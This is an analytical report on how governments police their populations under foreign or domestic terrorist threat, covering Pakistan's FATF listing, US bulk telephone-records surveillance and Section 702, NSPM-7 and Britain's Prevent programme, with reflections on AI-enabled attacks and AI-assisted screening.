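The dates help separate the two kinds of pressure. The listing came eight months before the Pulwama bombing, so India's air strike cannot have started the process. India bombed Pakistan over an attack by Jaish, but the most prominent man Pakistan jailed was the founder of Lashkar. The two pressures still can't be fully separated, because the threat of Indian strikes continued throughout and India also lobbied inside the task force. Hudson Institute's *FAFT's grey list suits Pakistan's jihadi ambitions* suggests that Pakistan went further than before because India, France and the United States threatened it with the blacklist. Earlier listings had ended after mostly technical changes.

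Saeed has stayed in prison even though the pressure that helped put him there has ended. The analyst Michael Kugelman warned in The Diplomat's *Pakistan Comes Off the FATF Grey List. Can It Stay the Course?* (2022) that Pakistan could reverse such convictions, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that he was still there more than three years later. But his organisation survived. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2022* found that Pakistan had not completed its pledge to dismantle all terrorist groups, and American researchers cited in NDTV's *Pakistan still sheltering terrorist groups targeting India, warns US report* list Lashkar and Jaish as active in 2026.

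Financial pressure probably lasted longer because outsiders could check each condition and keep the penalty in place until Pakistan met it. India could not keep its army at the border indefinitely, and withdrew most of it in late 2002. A threat of war gives a government reason to make quick arrests that it can quietly reverse after the troops withdraw.

### Whom the police arrested

The January 2002 sweep missed many militants and caught many other people. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported more than 1,400 arrests in the first wave and found that most of those held belonged to two legal political parties, one Sunni and one Shia. Both parties had ties to sectarian killings inside Pakistan but little to do with the attack on India's parliament. Most detainees were political workers rather than armed men, and they were easier to find than Lashkar's fighters, many of whom had gone underground.

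Amnesty International's *Pakistan crackdown sectarian violence must not jeopardise rights* noted that the police held most of the detainees under a public-order law that allowed three months' detention without trial. Officials said they suspected the detainees "could indulge in activities threatening public peace", a very loose standard for preventive policing. Musharraf also promised to register religious schools and monitor their teaching. This would have put many pupils and teachers who had never joined an armed group under official supervision, but the government enforced little of it.

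Pakistan's repression of its mainstream opposition had other causes. A foreign threat may give a government an excuse to arrest opponents, but Pakistan's rulers were already repressing theirs before the crises with India. Human Rights Watch describes the government's efforts to contain an alliance of the country's two largest parties in early 2001, months before the crisis with India. Former prime minister Imran Khan had been in prison since August 2023 when Indian missiles hit Pakistan in 2025.

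India meant its 2025 strikes to punish Pakistan's army for protecting militants, but the army came out of the fighting more popular and more powerful. Its chief, Asim Munir, became a field marshal two weeks after Operation Sindoor began, and a constitutional amendment that November gave him wider command and lifelong immunity from prosecution. This is close to what Gibler's work on disputed territory predicts, since the threat to the homeland made it easier to concentrate power.

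India also tightened control. After the Pahalgam attack, its security forces detained well over 1,000 people in Kashmir for questioning and demolished the family homes of several suspected militants. India was reacting to the violence itself, as nobody was threatening to punish it for the attack. Its measures burdened the wider population at least as much as anything Pakistan did in response to Indian threats.

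### The claim that nuclear weapons shelter militants

Many Indian strategists draw nearly the opposite lesson from these crises. They argue that nuclear weapons protect a government that tolerates militants, because a victim afraid of nuclear war will not retaliate seriously. Their argument applies what scholars call the stability-instability paradox, the idea that smaller attacks become safer when neither side dares to start a large war. When Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian Kashmir in 1999, a year after the nuclear tests, India fought them without crossing the line that divides Kashmir. India also held back in 2002 and 2008.

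If the claim is right, mutual deterrence between states weakens the pressure on them to control their own populations. In the inequality above, Pakistan's arsenal reduces both the chance of retaliation and the damage India dares to inflict, so Pakistan can tolerate the risk of leaving the groups alone.

India's later conduct supports only part of this. It sent soldiers across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed Pakistan itself in 2019, and hit air bases in 2025, so Pakistan's arsenal did not prevent retaliation. In an interview with Deshpande (2026), *The political resolve was to do something big*, General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior military officer in 2025, describes the change as a rejection of "nuclear blackmail". Yet each confrontation ended within days, and India did not try to occupy territory or destroy the Pakistani army. Nuclear weapons seem to limit how much a government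 can lose by tolerating militants, and Pakistan has so far found those losses bearable.

Pakistan's efforts against other groups show that ability alone doesn't determine which militants it fights. The Pakistani Taliban and Baloch separatists kill Pakistani soldiers and civilians, and the army has fought them for years without much success. Deaths from terrorism rose from 365 in 2019 to 4,001 in 2025, according to NDTV. Pakistan might therefore fail to stop some attacks on India even if it tried.

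### Liability for leaked nuclear material

After 2001, American strategists considered using a similar threat against states to prevent nuclear terrorism. In 2005 Anders Corr proposed a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would punish a state whose poor security let terrorists obtain a bomb. In 2006 the former diplomat Robert Gallucci called for "expanded deterrence" against governments that transferred nuclear material or let it leak. In 2007 Caitlin Talmadge examined how nuclear forensics, which compares the composition of material or bomb debris with samples from known sources, might make such threats believable.

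The doctrine would push governments mainly towards the two mildest levels of control, guarding materials and vetting people with access, and these would bring most of the benefit. A government that expected to lose a city over one stolen shipment might go further and watch suspected groups, as Ayres and Flowers feared.

Michael Levi objected in a 2008 report for the Council on Foreign Relations that threatening states for being careless with nuclear material could be both unbelievable and harmful. If a corrupt Russian guard sold some uranium, an American president would be unlikely to respond by attacking a country with thousands of warheads. A government that discovered a theft might also hide it for fear of punishment, when a prompt warning would give the best chance of recovering the material. And states would be less willing to let American experts help with security if what they learned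 might later count as evidence of negligence. Levi preferred to reserve threats of retaliation for deliberate transfers, which a government can choose not to make.

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, two months after Abdul Qadeer Khan's confession. It imposes duties on every state but does not threaten collective punishment. States must refuse to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw attempts to obtain them. They must also account for dangerous materials, protect them physically, and control exports and borders. A committee collects reports and arranges assistance, but the resolution sets no automatic penalty for states that fail to comply.

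This is a legal form of in-group policing, since each state answers for offenders under its own jurisdiction. It doesn't require anyone to monitor a whole population or look for radical opinions, so Bostrom's "delinquent" state, which refuses to watch its citizens, could comply fully. The resolution would already cover a biological weapon that someone made with AI's help, but it doesn't require states to guard the model.

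### When nobody can trace the attack

All these arrangements depend on attribution, the process of working out who was responsible, but leaders do not always wait for it. On 30 September 2026 the Omani co-pilot of a flydubai flight to Israel attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe. The next day, with the motive still unknown, President Trump suggested that Iran might be involved and promised that if so it would "be hit, very hard", according to The New Indian Express's *FlyDubai row* (2026). Investigators in the United Arab Emirates concluded within days that the co-pilot had planned a terrorist act, but they did not reveal why, according to Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026). Two weeks later India's defence minister cited the same man as an example of a lone attacker.

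An attack made with AI could be much harder to trace than a nuclear one. Plutonium comes from a limited number of reactors, and investigators can measure its composition. An open-weight model is identical wherever it runs, so recognising the model would not identify the attacker or the country. Even the attacker's location may be misleading. An American company might have trained the model, a thief in a second country might have leaked it, and someone in a third might have used it on servers rented in a fourth. A state applying a doctrine of negligence would have to decide which of those governments had been negligent.

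Suppose retaliation would do a government 100 units of damage, and strict policing would prevent one attack a year from its soil. If the victim correctly traces half of such attacks, policing spares the government an average of 50 units of damage a year. If the victim traces one in ten, policing spares it only 10, and the government has little reason to bother. The victim could restore the full incentive by blaming its main rival for every attack it cannot trace. But the rival would then be punished for attacks from other countries too, which surveillance at home could not stop.

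The effect of a foreign threat also depends on the kind of attack. A government already has a strong reason to stop a citizen from releasing a contagious virus, because the virus would kill its own people, so a foreign threat adds little. It has much less reason of its own to stop a hacker who uses AI to black out only a rival's cities. Fear of retaliation might then be its main motive for control, and the hacker might also be useful to the government, as militants in Kashmir have been to Pakistan.

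Levi's warning about hidden thefts applies even more strongly to model weights. A thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so a government might be the only one to know about the theft. If it expected retaliation for whatever the thief did next, it would be tempted to hide the theft, and other countries would lose time they needed to prepare.

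## Mass data collection and domestic terrorism policing in the United States since 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government collected records of most Americans' telephone calls solely because it feared another attack. No foreign power had threatened to punish the United States for terrorists living on its soil, as India later threatened to punish Pakistan.

### From one telephone number to 420,000

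The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of phone calls in late 2001 on presidential authority. Each record gave the numbers involved and the call's date and length, but not what was said. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers government requests in secret, first approved the programme in May 2006. The public learned of it in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

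The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. It argued that the whole collection was relevant because terrorists' calls were hidden among everyone else's. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, rejected this reading in 2014. In *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), its chairman told Congress that the records had no link to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that a definition of "relevant" covering the entire country had no limits. The law also allowed only the FBI to obtain records, but the NSA was collecting them. Two of the board's five members disagreed with its recommendation to end the programme, but a federal appeals court also found the programme unlawful in 2015.

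NSA analysts could not simply browse the database. They started from a "seed", usually a telephone number, after one of 22 officials had found reasonable grounds to suspect a link with a terrorist organisation. The software then listed every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with those (the third). If each number has k new contacts, the total is

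1 + k + k² + k³

Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2013) reported that the government illustrated this with an example in which each person had three contacts, which gives 40 numbers, and stressed that analysts could see only "a tiny fraction" of the records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) assumed 75 contacts each, which gives more than 420,000 numbers from a single seed. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. With 75 contacts each, those seeds would have reached over 120 million numbers, but the true total was probably lower because many people share contacts.

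From 2012, the NSA could run these searches automatically and put the results in a separate store. Analysts could search that store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspecting the person whose number they searched for.

The rules gave lawful dissent only partial protection. The NSA could not treat an American's number as suspicious solely because of activities protected by the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. But it could count attending a rally, going to a place of worship or posting about politics against someone if it also had another reason. The board found no deliberate abuse, though it thought the database's existence could discourage people from calling journalists or campaign groups.

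### What the records were worth

Officials claimed that NSA surveillance had prevented as many as 54 terrorist acts, according to Common Dreams (2014). The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, later agreed that only 13 of the 54 had any connection with the United States. The figure also covered both the collection of telephone records and other programmes that collected the content of foreigners' messages.

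*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a New America paper by Cahall, Bergen and Schneider, examined the cases of 225 people recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups and charged in the United States since 2001. It found that most investigations began with ordinary methods such as informants and tips. SC Magazine reported that the NSA's telephone records played a notable role in 1.8 per cent of cases, or about four, and that all NSA programmes together prompted 7.5 per cent, or about 17.

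A critic on Lawfare, a national security law website, called the study "fatally flawed". American prosecutions are an incomplete measure of an agency that works mainly abroad, since a plot that soldiers or foreign police break up may never reach an American court. That objection is weaker for the telephone records programme, which was meant especially to find terrorists inside the United States.

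The oversight board saw classified evidence and found no threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who was not planning an attack. A jury convicted him in 2013 of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that the collection of the records had been illegal but upheld his conviction.

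The intelligence agencies also valued the records for showing when a foreign plot had no contacts in the United States, so that investigators could concentrate elsewhere. Medine questioned whether this justified collecting everyone's records, and noted that most of the programme's other leads duplicated what the FBI was finding on its own.

Supporters could also defend the programme as insurance. Suppose it had a 1 per cent chance each year of stopping an attack that would kill 3,000 people. It would save an average of 30 lives a year, but would still have a 93 per cent chance of stopping no attacks in seven years, so a record without successes is weak evidence against it. If the feared attack used an AI-designed pathogen that could kill millions, a government could justify the same programme with a far smaller chance of success, and almost no record of failure would persuade it to stop.

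### A million false alarms

The NSA said it always began with a suspect and did not search the database for suspicious patterns. A government looking for an unknown lone attacker has no suspect to start from, so it would have to screen everyone.

Take a country of 100 million adults that contains 100 plotters. A test is 99 per cent accurate both ways if it flags 99 per cent of plotters and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. It would find 99 plotters and flag 999,999 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

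sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where s is the share of plotters the test catches, b is the share of plotters in the population, and f is the share of innocent people wrongly flagged. With s at 0.99, b at one in a million and f at 0.01, the answer is about one in 10,000. Lowering f helps a great deal.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|
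| 1 in 100 | 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that data could not produce a good enough test. Jeff Jonas was a data scientist at IBM and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Companies can predict credit card fraud because they have vast numbers of past frauds to learn from. Terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another, so software has little to learn a pattern from. Jonas and Harper concluded from the 2001 attacks that agencies should instead get better at combining information about specific suspects. The government already knew about two of the hijackers and knew they were in the country.

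A false alarm about terrorism can also have more serious consequences than one about credit card fraud. Schneier (2006) pointed out in *Data Mining for Terrorists* that a false alarm about a credit card leads to a telephone call. One about terrorism can lead to an investigation into someone's friends and finances, and Harper (2007) warned a Senate committee that lawful behaviour would trigger such investigations.

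At the same hearing, the technology policy researcher Taipale (2007) defended predictive tools and argued that features such as tamper-proof records of every search would let existing oversight keep working. Such records would help catch an officer who looked up a neighbour, but they would not protect the million people whom the software had flagged without any misuse by officers.

### What better AI would change

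The best reply to the arithmetic is that police can combine several tests, but the tests' mistakes would rarely be unrelated. If the mistakes were unrelated, a second test that was also 99 per cent accurate would cut the number of innocent people flagged from a million to 10,000 and still flag 98 of the plotters. A third would leave about 100 innocent people and 97 plotters. But a chemistry student writing a dissertation on extremism might look alarming in library records, shopping records and search history alike.

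AI could also make each check much cheaper. If a human investigator spent eight hours on each flagged person, checking a million people would take about 4,400 investigators a full year. An AI system could read the same files and might clear most people without human review. That would spare innocent people a visit from the police, but it would also remove one of the main practical limits on how many people a government can investigate.

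AI might partly overcome the shortage of examples as well. A language model can work out from general knowledge of biology what preparing an anthrax attack involves, so it could recognise the preparations without having seen a hundred earlier attacks. Jonas and Harper were writing about software that learned from past cases, so this is a weakness in their argument today. But the model helps only if the plotter leaves a record of the preparations, and careful plotters would try to make theirs look like ordinary laboratory work.

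The scarcity of attackers would still make it hard to know whether any such system worked. If a model correctly flagged all 30 plotters in a trial, statisticians could be 95 per cent confident only that it would miss fewer than about one in ten. Known plotters may also differ from unknown ones. Informants found many of the plotters in New America's sample, so a model trained on that sample would partly learn to recognise the kind of person informants find. Loners who told nobody, who matter most to the argument about AI weapons, would be missing from the data.

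### Two powers that lapsed

Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 in 2015. The USA FREEDOM Act left the records with the telephone companies and required the government to get a court order for those it wanted, which could extend two hops from a suspect, to the contacts of the suspect's contacts. Landau and Lubin (2020) describe how even this narrower programme collected hundreds of millions of records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that 14 court orders in one year produced 434 million records, some of them duplicates, about more than 19 million telephone numbers. This averages well over a million numbers per order. The board had earlier assumed 75 contacts per number, which would give fewer than 6,000 numbers within two hops of each starting number, but one busy line, such as a call centre's, can link thousands of strangers.

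In June 2018 the NSA announced that it had deleted three years of records because of technical irregularities, and it later ended the programme. The programme had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. Its legal authority expired in March 2020, a little over 18 years after it began. Americans got rid of a mass surveillance programme, but only after a leak, a court defeat and clear evidence that it was not worth the money.

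Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has proved harder to give up because it is more useful. It lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. The law also helped to stop an attack in 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda email address in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway, wrote to it to ask about making explosives. Monitoring a known suspect led the agency to a plotter it had not known about, without the need for records of everyone's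 calls.

The collection targets foreigners, but it also picks up messages from Americans who write to them, and the FBI can search the data for those Americans' names without a warrant. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched for 133 people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, about 57,000 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* reports that in 2024 Congress made 56 changes to the law governing these searches, but that supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers prove. The count had already fallen by more than half in 2023, so much of the decline came from earlier changes inside the FBI.

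Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had just rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) traces the collapse in Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democrats turned against the law because they distrusted the people who would use it, and the terrorist threat had little to do with their decision.

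Collection continued after the law expired because the surveillance court had approved another year of it on 17 March 2026, and existing orders remain valid until they run out. The Brennan Center notes that Yahoo refused to obey a similar order in 2008, after an earlier law lapsed, and the court made it comply. After March 2027 the government would generally need a court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

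By early December Congress had not decided whether to restore the law. Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill before the Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The Democratic congressman Jim Himes, who wants it renewed, expects that next year "it's going to be a very different 702", as Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Civil liberties groups want to wait for the new Congress. They hope it will require warrants and stop agencies from buying Americans' data from private companies, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026).

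### NSPM-7 and organised political violence

Policing of domestic terrorism has grown even as these surveillance laws have come under pressure. In 2008 the Justice Department let FBI agents open "assessments", preliminary inquiries into people or groups, without factual evidence of wrongdoing. The *New York Times* later reported that agents had opened more than 82,000 in two years.

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It directs the FBI's joint terrorism task forces, which bring together federal agents and local police, to investigate networks that foment political violence and to intervene before anyone is hurt. It also directs the Treasury to trace the networks' funding and the tax authorities to check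 that no tax-exempt organisation finances political violence.

NSPM-7 creates no new crime. Most of the controversy concerns a passage that lists motives for recent attacks, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and extremism on migration, race and gender. Americans may lawfully hold all of these opinions. Three days before the memorandum, Trump had declared antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists, a "domestic terrorist organization", although American law has no procedure for designating domestic groups as such.

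In December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told the FBI to compile a list of groups whose acts might amount to domestic terrorism, search its existing files for intelligence on antifa and set up cash rewards for information. A domestic group that does not know it is on an internal list has no remedy comparable to the court challenge available to designated foreign terrorist organisations. The organisations on the Attorney General's list in the 1940s similarly lacked such a remedy.

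The best-known prosecution concerns an attack before the memorandum. On 4 July 2025 someone shot a police officer in the neck outside an immigration detention centre in Alvarado, Texas, during a protest with fireworks and vandalism. The officer survived. In October prosecutors accused members of what they called an antifa cell of providing material support to terrorists, and five people pleaded guilty the next month. Prosecutors also charged a man who had not been at the protest with concealing evidence, because he had moved a box of anarchist pamphlets. They said he was hiding proof of a conspiracy, while his supporters said he was being punished for owning political literature.

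Defenders of NSPM-7 argue that it targets violence and the people who fund it, and that waiting for the next assassination would be irresponsible. The threat they describe is real, as Daniel Byman and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies counted five left-wing attacks and plots in the first half of 2025, compared with one from the far right. FBI guidelines also forbid agents from investigating Americans solely to monitor protected speech.

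Civil liberties groups reply that "solely" is a weak protection, since an agent can nearly always find a second reason. They also object that the memorandum's list of motives describes only the administration's opponents. Byman and McCabe's longer count supports this objection, with 13 people killed by left-wing attackers in the previous decade and 112 by right-wing attackers. Republicans had made a similar complaint in 2021, when the Justice Department told the FBI to address threats against school officials and the FBI began to label such cases. They feared these steps would intimidate parents who protested lawfully at school board meetings.

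Opinions are also a poor way to find plotters. Suppose that 10 million of the country's 100 million adults are hostile to capitalism, and that 90 of the 100 plotters are among them. Police who looked only at that group would find nine plotters per million people instead of one, but 9,999,910 of the 10 million would be harmless, and the police would miss the ten plotters who held other views. The FBI did much the same when it picked COINTELPRO targets for their "potential" for violence. A future administration worried about attacks on data centres could add hostility to AI companies to the list of motives.

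It is too early to say whether NSPM-7 has prevented any attacks, but it has already made political belief part of the official description of a terrorist threat. The government issued it without foreign pressure, in response to attacks that involved no weapon more powerful than a rifle.

### How other governments respond to terrorism

In *Does Terrorism Threaten Human Rights?* (2010), the economists Axel Dreher, Martin Gassebner and Lars Siemers studied 111 countries from 1973 to 2002. More terrorism was associated with more state killings, torture and political imprisonment. They found no effect on empowerment rights, which include free speech, religious freedom and the right to take part in politics.

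*Transnational Terror and Human Rights* (Piazza and Walsh, 2009) also found more killings and disappearances after international terrorist attacks, but no clear change in torture or political imprisonment. The two studies therefore agree that governments become more violent towards suspects, but neither found that governments generally restrict speech.

This result is better for lawful dissent than the American cases would suggest, but the studies could easily have missed what happened in the United States. They used scores based on annual human rights reports, which would barely reflect a secret database of telephone calls. Causation is also hard to establish, because repression can provoke terrorism as well as follow it.

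Laws are easier to compare than secret practices. Mariaelisa Epifanio (2011) recorded the counterterrorism measures that 20 Western democracies adopted after September 2001, including longer detention without charge and wider powers to intercept messages. The measures varied greatly, even though al-Qaeda had threatened the West as a whole. The United States and Britain were among the countries that restricted liberties most.

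Public fear explains only part of this. Amélie Godefroidt (2023) combined 325 studies of how terrorism affects political attitudes, covering more than 400,000 people. Attacks made people more hostile to outsiders, more conservative and more supportive of their leaders, but the average effects were small. When a government wants new powers after an attack, the public may accept them without having demanded them. The agencies themselves may also want these powers. In Tiberiu Dragu's (2011) mathematical model, an agency responsible for preventing terrorism wants less privacy after an attack even when reducing privacy would not make anyone safer.

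## Britain's Prevent programme and the monitoring of radicalisation

Britain also looks for future terrorists among people who have committed no crime, but its main programme for this, Prevent, relies on teachers and nurses rather than telephone records. Prevent began in 2003 and aims to stop radicalisation, the process by which people come to support or use political violence. In 2015, after hundreds of Britons had travelled to Syria and Iraq, Parliament required public bodies by law to take part. The government feared attacks at home, and no foreign power had threatened to punish Britain for its citizens' actions.

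### From referral to closure

The Prevent duty covers schools, universities, health services, councils, police and prisons in England, Wales and Scotland. Under the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), staff should "notice, check, share". A teacher worried about a pupil checks with the colleague responsible for safeguarding and, if still worried, sends a form to the police. Relatives and friends can make referrals too.

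*Lessons for Prevent* (2025), which the barrister David Anderson wrote as interim Prevent commissioner, describes what happens after someone is referred to Prevent. Counterterrorism police check the person's name against their records. A case officer then decides whether there might be a Prevent issue, "however minor", and if so asks other agencies for information. The officer can send the case further only if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism. In 2023–24 the police stopped 87 per cent of cases before that point and passed most of them to other services.

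The remaining cases go to a Channel panel, which meets monthly. The local council chairs the panel, and its members include police, health, education and social services. A panel that adopts a case can offer help with schooling, housing or mental health. It can also provide a mentor, often someone who can discuss religion or politics with the person, usually for at least four to six sessions. The person must consent, or a parent must if the person is under 18. The panel closes the case when it thinks the risk has fallen enough, and reviews it six and 12 months later.

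The police may keep watching the case of someone who refuses help, because officers can manage it themselves alongside other agencies. The police keep records of closed referrals for six years and may share Prevent information with MI5, the domestic intelligence service, to protect national security. Taking part in Channel does not appear on the criminal-record checks that employers use.

### Whom people refer

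Prevent received 10,293 referrals about 9,957 people in the year to September 2025, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. This was 39 per cent more than in the previous year and the highest since records began in 2015. Children aged 11 to 15 accounted for 36 per cent of referrals, 16- and 17-year-olds for 13 per cent, and children aged 10 or under for 4 per cent. More than a third of the people referred had a recorded mental health or neurodevelopmental condition, most often autism.

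| Type of concern | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No identified ideology | About 5,800 | 56% |
| Extreme right-wing | 2,103 | 20% |
| Islamist | 860 | 8% |
| Fascination with extreme violence or mass killings | 818 | 8% |
| Several ideologies, none dominant | 353 | 3% |
| Incel (a hostile subculture of "involuntarily celibate" men) | 95 | 1% |
| Left-wing | 32 | 0.3% |

Channel panels adopted 1,810 cases, or 18 per cent of all referrals. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they adopted only 7 per cent of referrals with no identified ideology, and right-wing extremism made up 42 per cent of the cases they adopted.

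For many schools, a referral achieves little. The Children's Commissioner for England found that 79 per cent of the 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 closed without progressing. At least 65 per cent of the cases that schools and colleges had referred went back to them, and 93 per cent of those had not been discussed by a panel.

### Three referrals before the Southport attack

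On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, took a knife into a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He murdered three girls, Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar, and tried to kill eight other children and two adults. Police later found that he had made ricin, a deadly poison, at home and had a copy of an al-Qaeda training manual. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence with a minimum of 52 years.

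Rudakubana's school had referred him to Prevent three times. In December 2019, when he was 13, staff reported that he had looked up school shootings on a school computer. Within days he went to his former school with a hockey stick and attacked a pupil. In February 2021 the school passed on another pupil's concern about his posts on the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi, and that April it referred him again after a teacher saw that he had been reading about the 2017 London Bridge terrorist attack. Each time, the police closed the case at the initial assessment without sending it to a Channel panel.

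The local Prevent team had concluded that Rudakubana was "not in danger of being radicalised", according to The MJ's *Southport attack report highlights 'serious issues' with Prevent*. A learning review commissioned by the Home Office and counterterrorism police after the attack found that officers had put too much weight on the absence of a clear ideology and had closed the case too early, although they had enough evidence to take it further. Anderson agreed that the first referral should at least have led to more information-gathering, as a police assessor had recommended at the time. A panel might then have given Rudakubana a mentor.

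The public inquiry under the retired judge Adrian Fulford looked at every agency involved and published its first report in April 2026. It concluded that no organisation had taken responsibility for the danger Rudakubana posed and that his parents had obstructed the agencies, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southport Inquiry finds fundamental failure*. The clearest missed chance, which had nothing to do with ideology, came in March 2022, when police found Rudakubana on a bus with a knife and he admitted wanting to stab someone. The Mersey Reporter notes that they did not arrest him or search his home. Counter Terrorism Policing has accepted that it contributed to the collective failure.

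Rudakubana had shown an interest in several kinds of violence without adopting any cause, so a system built to detect ideology had little to detect. But his case gives little support to monitoring more people. Teachers had recorded what they saw and told the police, and several other agencies also knew about him, but the police and these agencies failed to act on what they knew.

Prevent can also fail when a person's ideology is clear. Ali Harbi Ali's school referred him to Prevent in 2014, and a Channel panel took on his case and arranged a mentor to discuss his beliefs. Ali hid his real views at their first meeting, and nobody arranged another. In 2021 he murdered the MP David Amess in support of Islamic State's cause. Anderson thinks Prevent might not have stopped him even without these errors.

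### Widening the programme to people fixated on violence

Before Southport, the government had been refocusing Prevent on ideology. William Shawcross, who reviewed the programme in 2023, complained that too many referrals concerned people with mixed or unclear beliefs. He said he knew of no terrorist attack in Britain by such a person. Anderson points out that this reasoning implies Prevent was right not to intervene with Rudakubana. He recommended that Prevent keep accepting people who are fascinated by mass killing, and that the government look into connecting the programme to a wider system for preventing violence.

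In June 2026 the government accepted all of Lord Anderson's recommendations (Home Office, *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' report*, 2026). Its guidance now says that someone can be referred without having a clear ideology. Police need a senior officer's approval to close the case of anyone referred more than once. In nine council areas, officials held monthly meetings about people who had left Prevent but still seemed potentially violent, and followed about 50 cases over a year. A new taskforce is considering how to manage such people nationally, and the inquiry's second report, due in spring 2027, will examine the same problem.

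No longer requiring an ideology makes Prevent less about judging people's opinions, but it also removes one of the few limits on whom a teacher should report. Very few of the many teenagers who watch violent videos attack anyone. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found that panels were already discussing more borderline cases, which made decisions more likely to differ between areas.

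The government is also testing the use of data and analytics to detect signs of risk on social media, and working with technology companies to identify people who may be about to engage with illegal terrorist material, much as AI companies report some users to the police. Until now, Prevent has usually found people only after someone who knew them became worried. Software that searches a whole platform would move Prevent from looking at named individuals towards monitoring the population.

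### When the state may act without an offence

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that a state has a duty to protect people from harm, and that it may sometimes use force or restrictions before anyone commits a crime. But they worry that governments use preventive orders to avoid the safeguards of a criminal trial. They argue that the state should start by presuming that people are harmless, choose the least restrictive measure that will work, and take away someone's liberty only after showing that the person poses a serious danger.

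By this standard, offering a teenager a mentor needs much less evidence than locking the teenager up. The Home Office makes a similar argument when it tells critics that Channel is voluntary and that a referral does not create a criminal record. However, people do not consent to the referral or to the police file that follows. Their consent to mentoring may not be entirely free either, if they know the police may manage their case when they refuse.

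Some people would instead weigh the danger by multiplying the chance of an attack by the number of deaths. Suppose someone has a one in 100,000 chance of attacking. If the attack would kill three people, the expected toll is 0.00003 deaths, which might justify a conversation with a mentor but not detention. If an AI-designed pathogen would kill a million, the expected toll is ten deaths, and detention starts to look reasonable. But a government that followed this rule would detain 99,999 harmless people for every attacker. Ashworth and Zedner's principles would forbid that, because the state could not show that any one of the 100,000 was dangerous. It is much less certain that a government would keep to those principles after a pathogen had killed a million people.

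Parliament can also create offences that apply earlier. British law already lets courts imprison people for life for preparing acts of terrorism, but a planned massacre with no political, religious, racial or ideological purpose does not count as terrorism. In March 2025 Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism law, proposed an offence of preparing to kill two or more people, whatever the motive. Prosecutors would have to prove the intention and some preparation to a jury, so the offence would give the accused far more protection than a secret assessment of risk. It would not cover someone who had not yet begun to prepare.

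Anderson also objects to more forceful action on practical grounds. Coercion catches harmless people and makes communities resentful, which may reduce the reports that police depend on.

### Whether risk assessments predict violence

Prevent officers now use a standard form, the Prevent Assessment Framework, to judge how susceptible someone is to radicalisation. Channel's earlier checklist had 22 factors, such as grievance and a need for identity or excitement, taken from a tool that prison psychologists had designed for convicted extremists. A 2019 Ministry of Justice study examined assessments of 171 people convicted of Islamist offences to see whether the factors fitted together sensibly. Because all of them had already offended, the study could not show whether the factors would distinguish a future attacker from an angry but harmless teenager.

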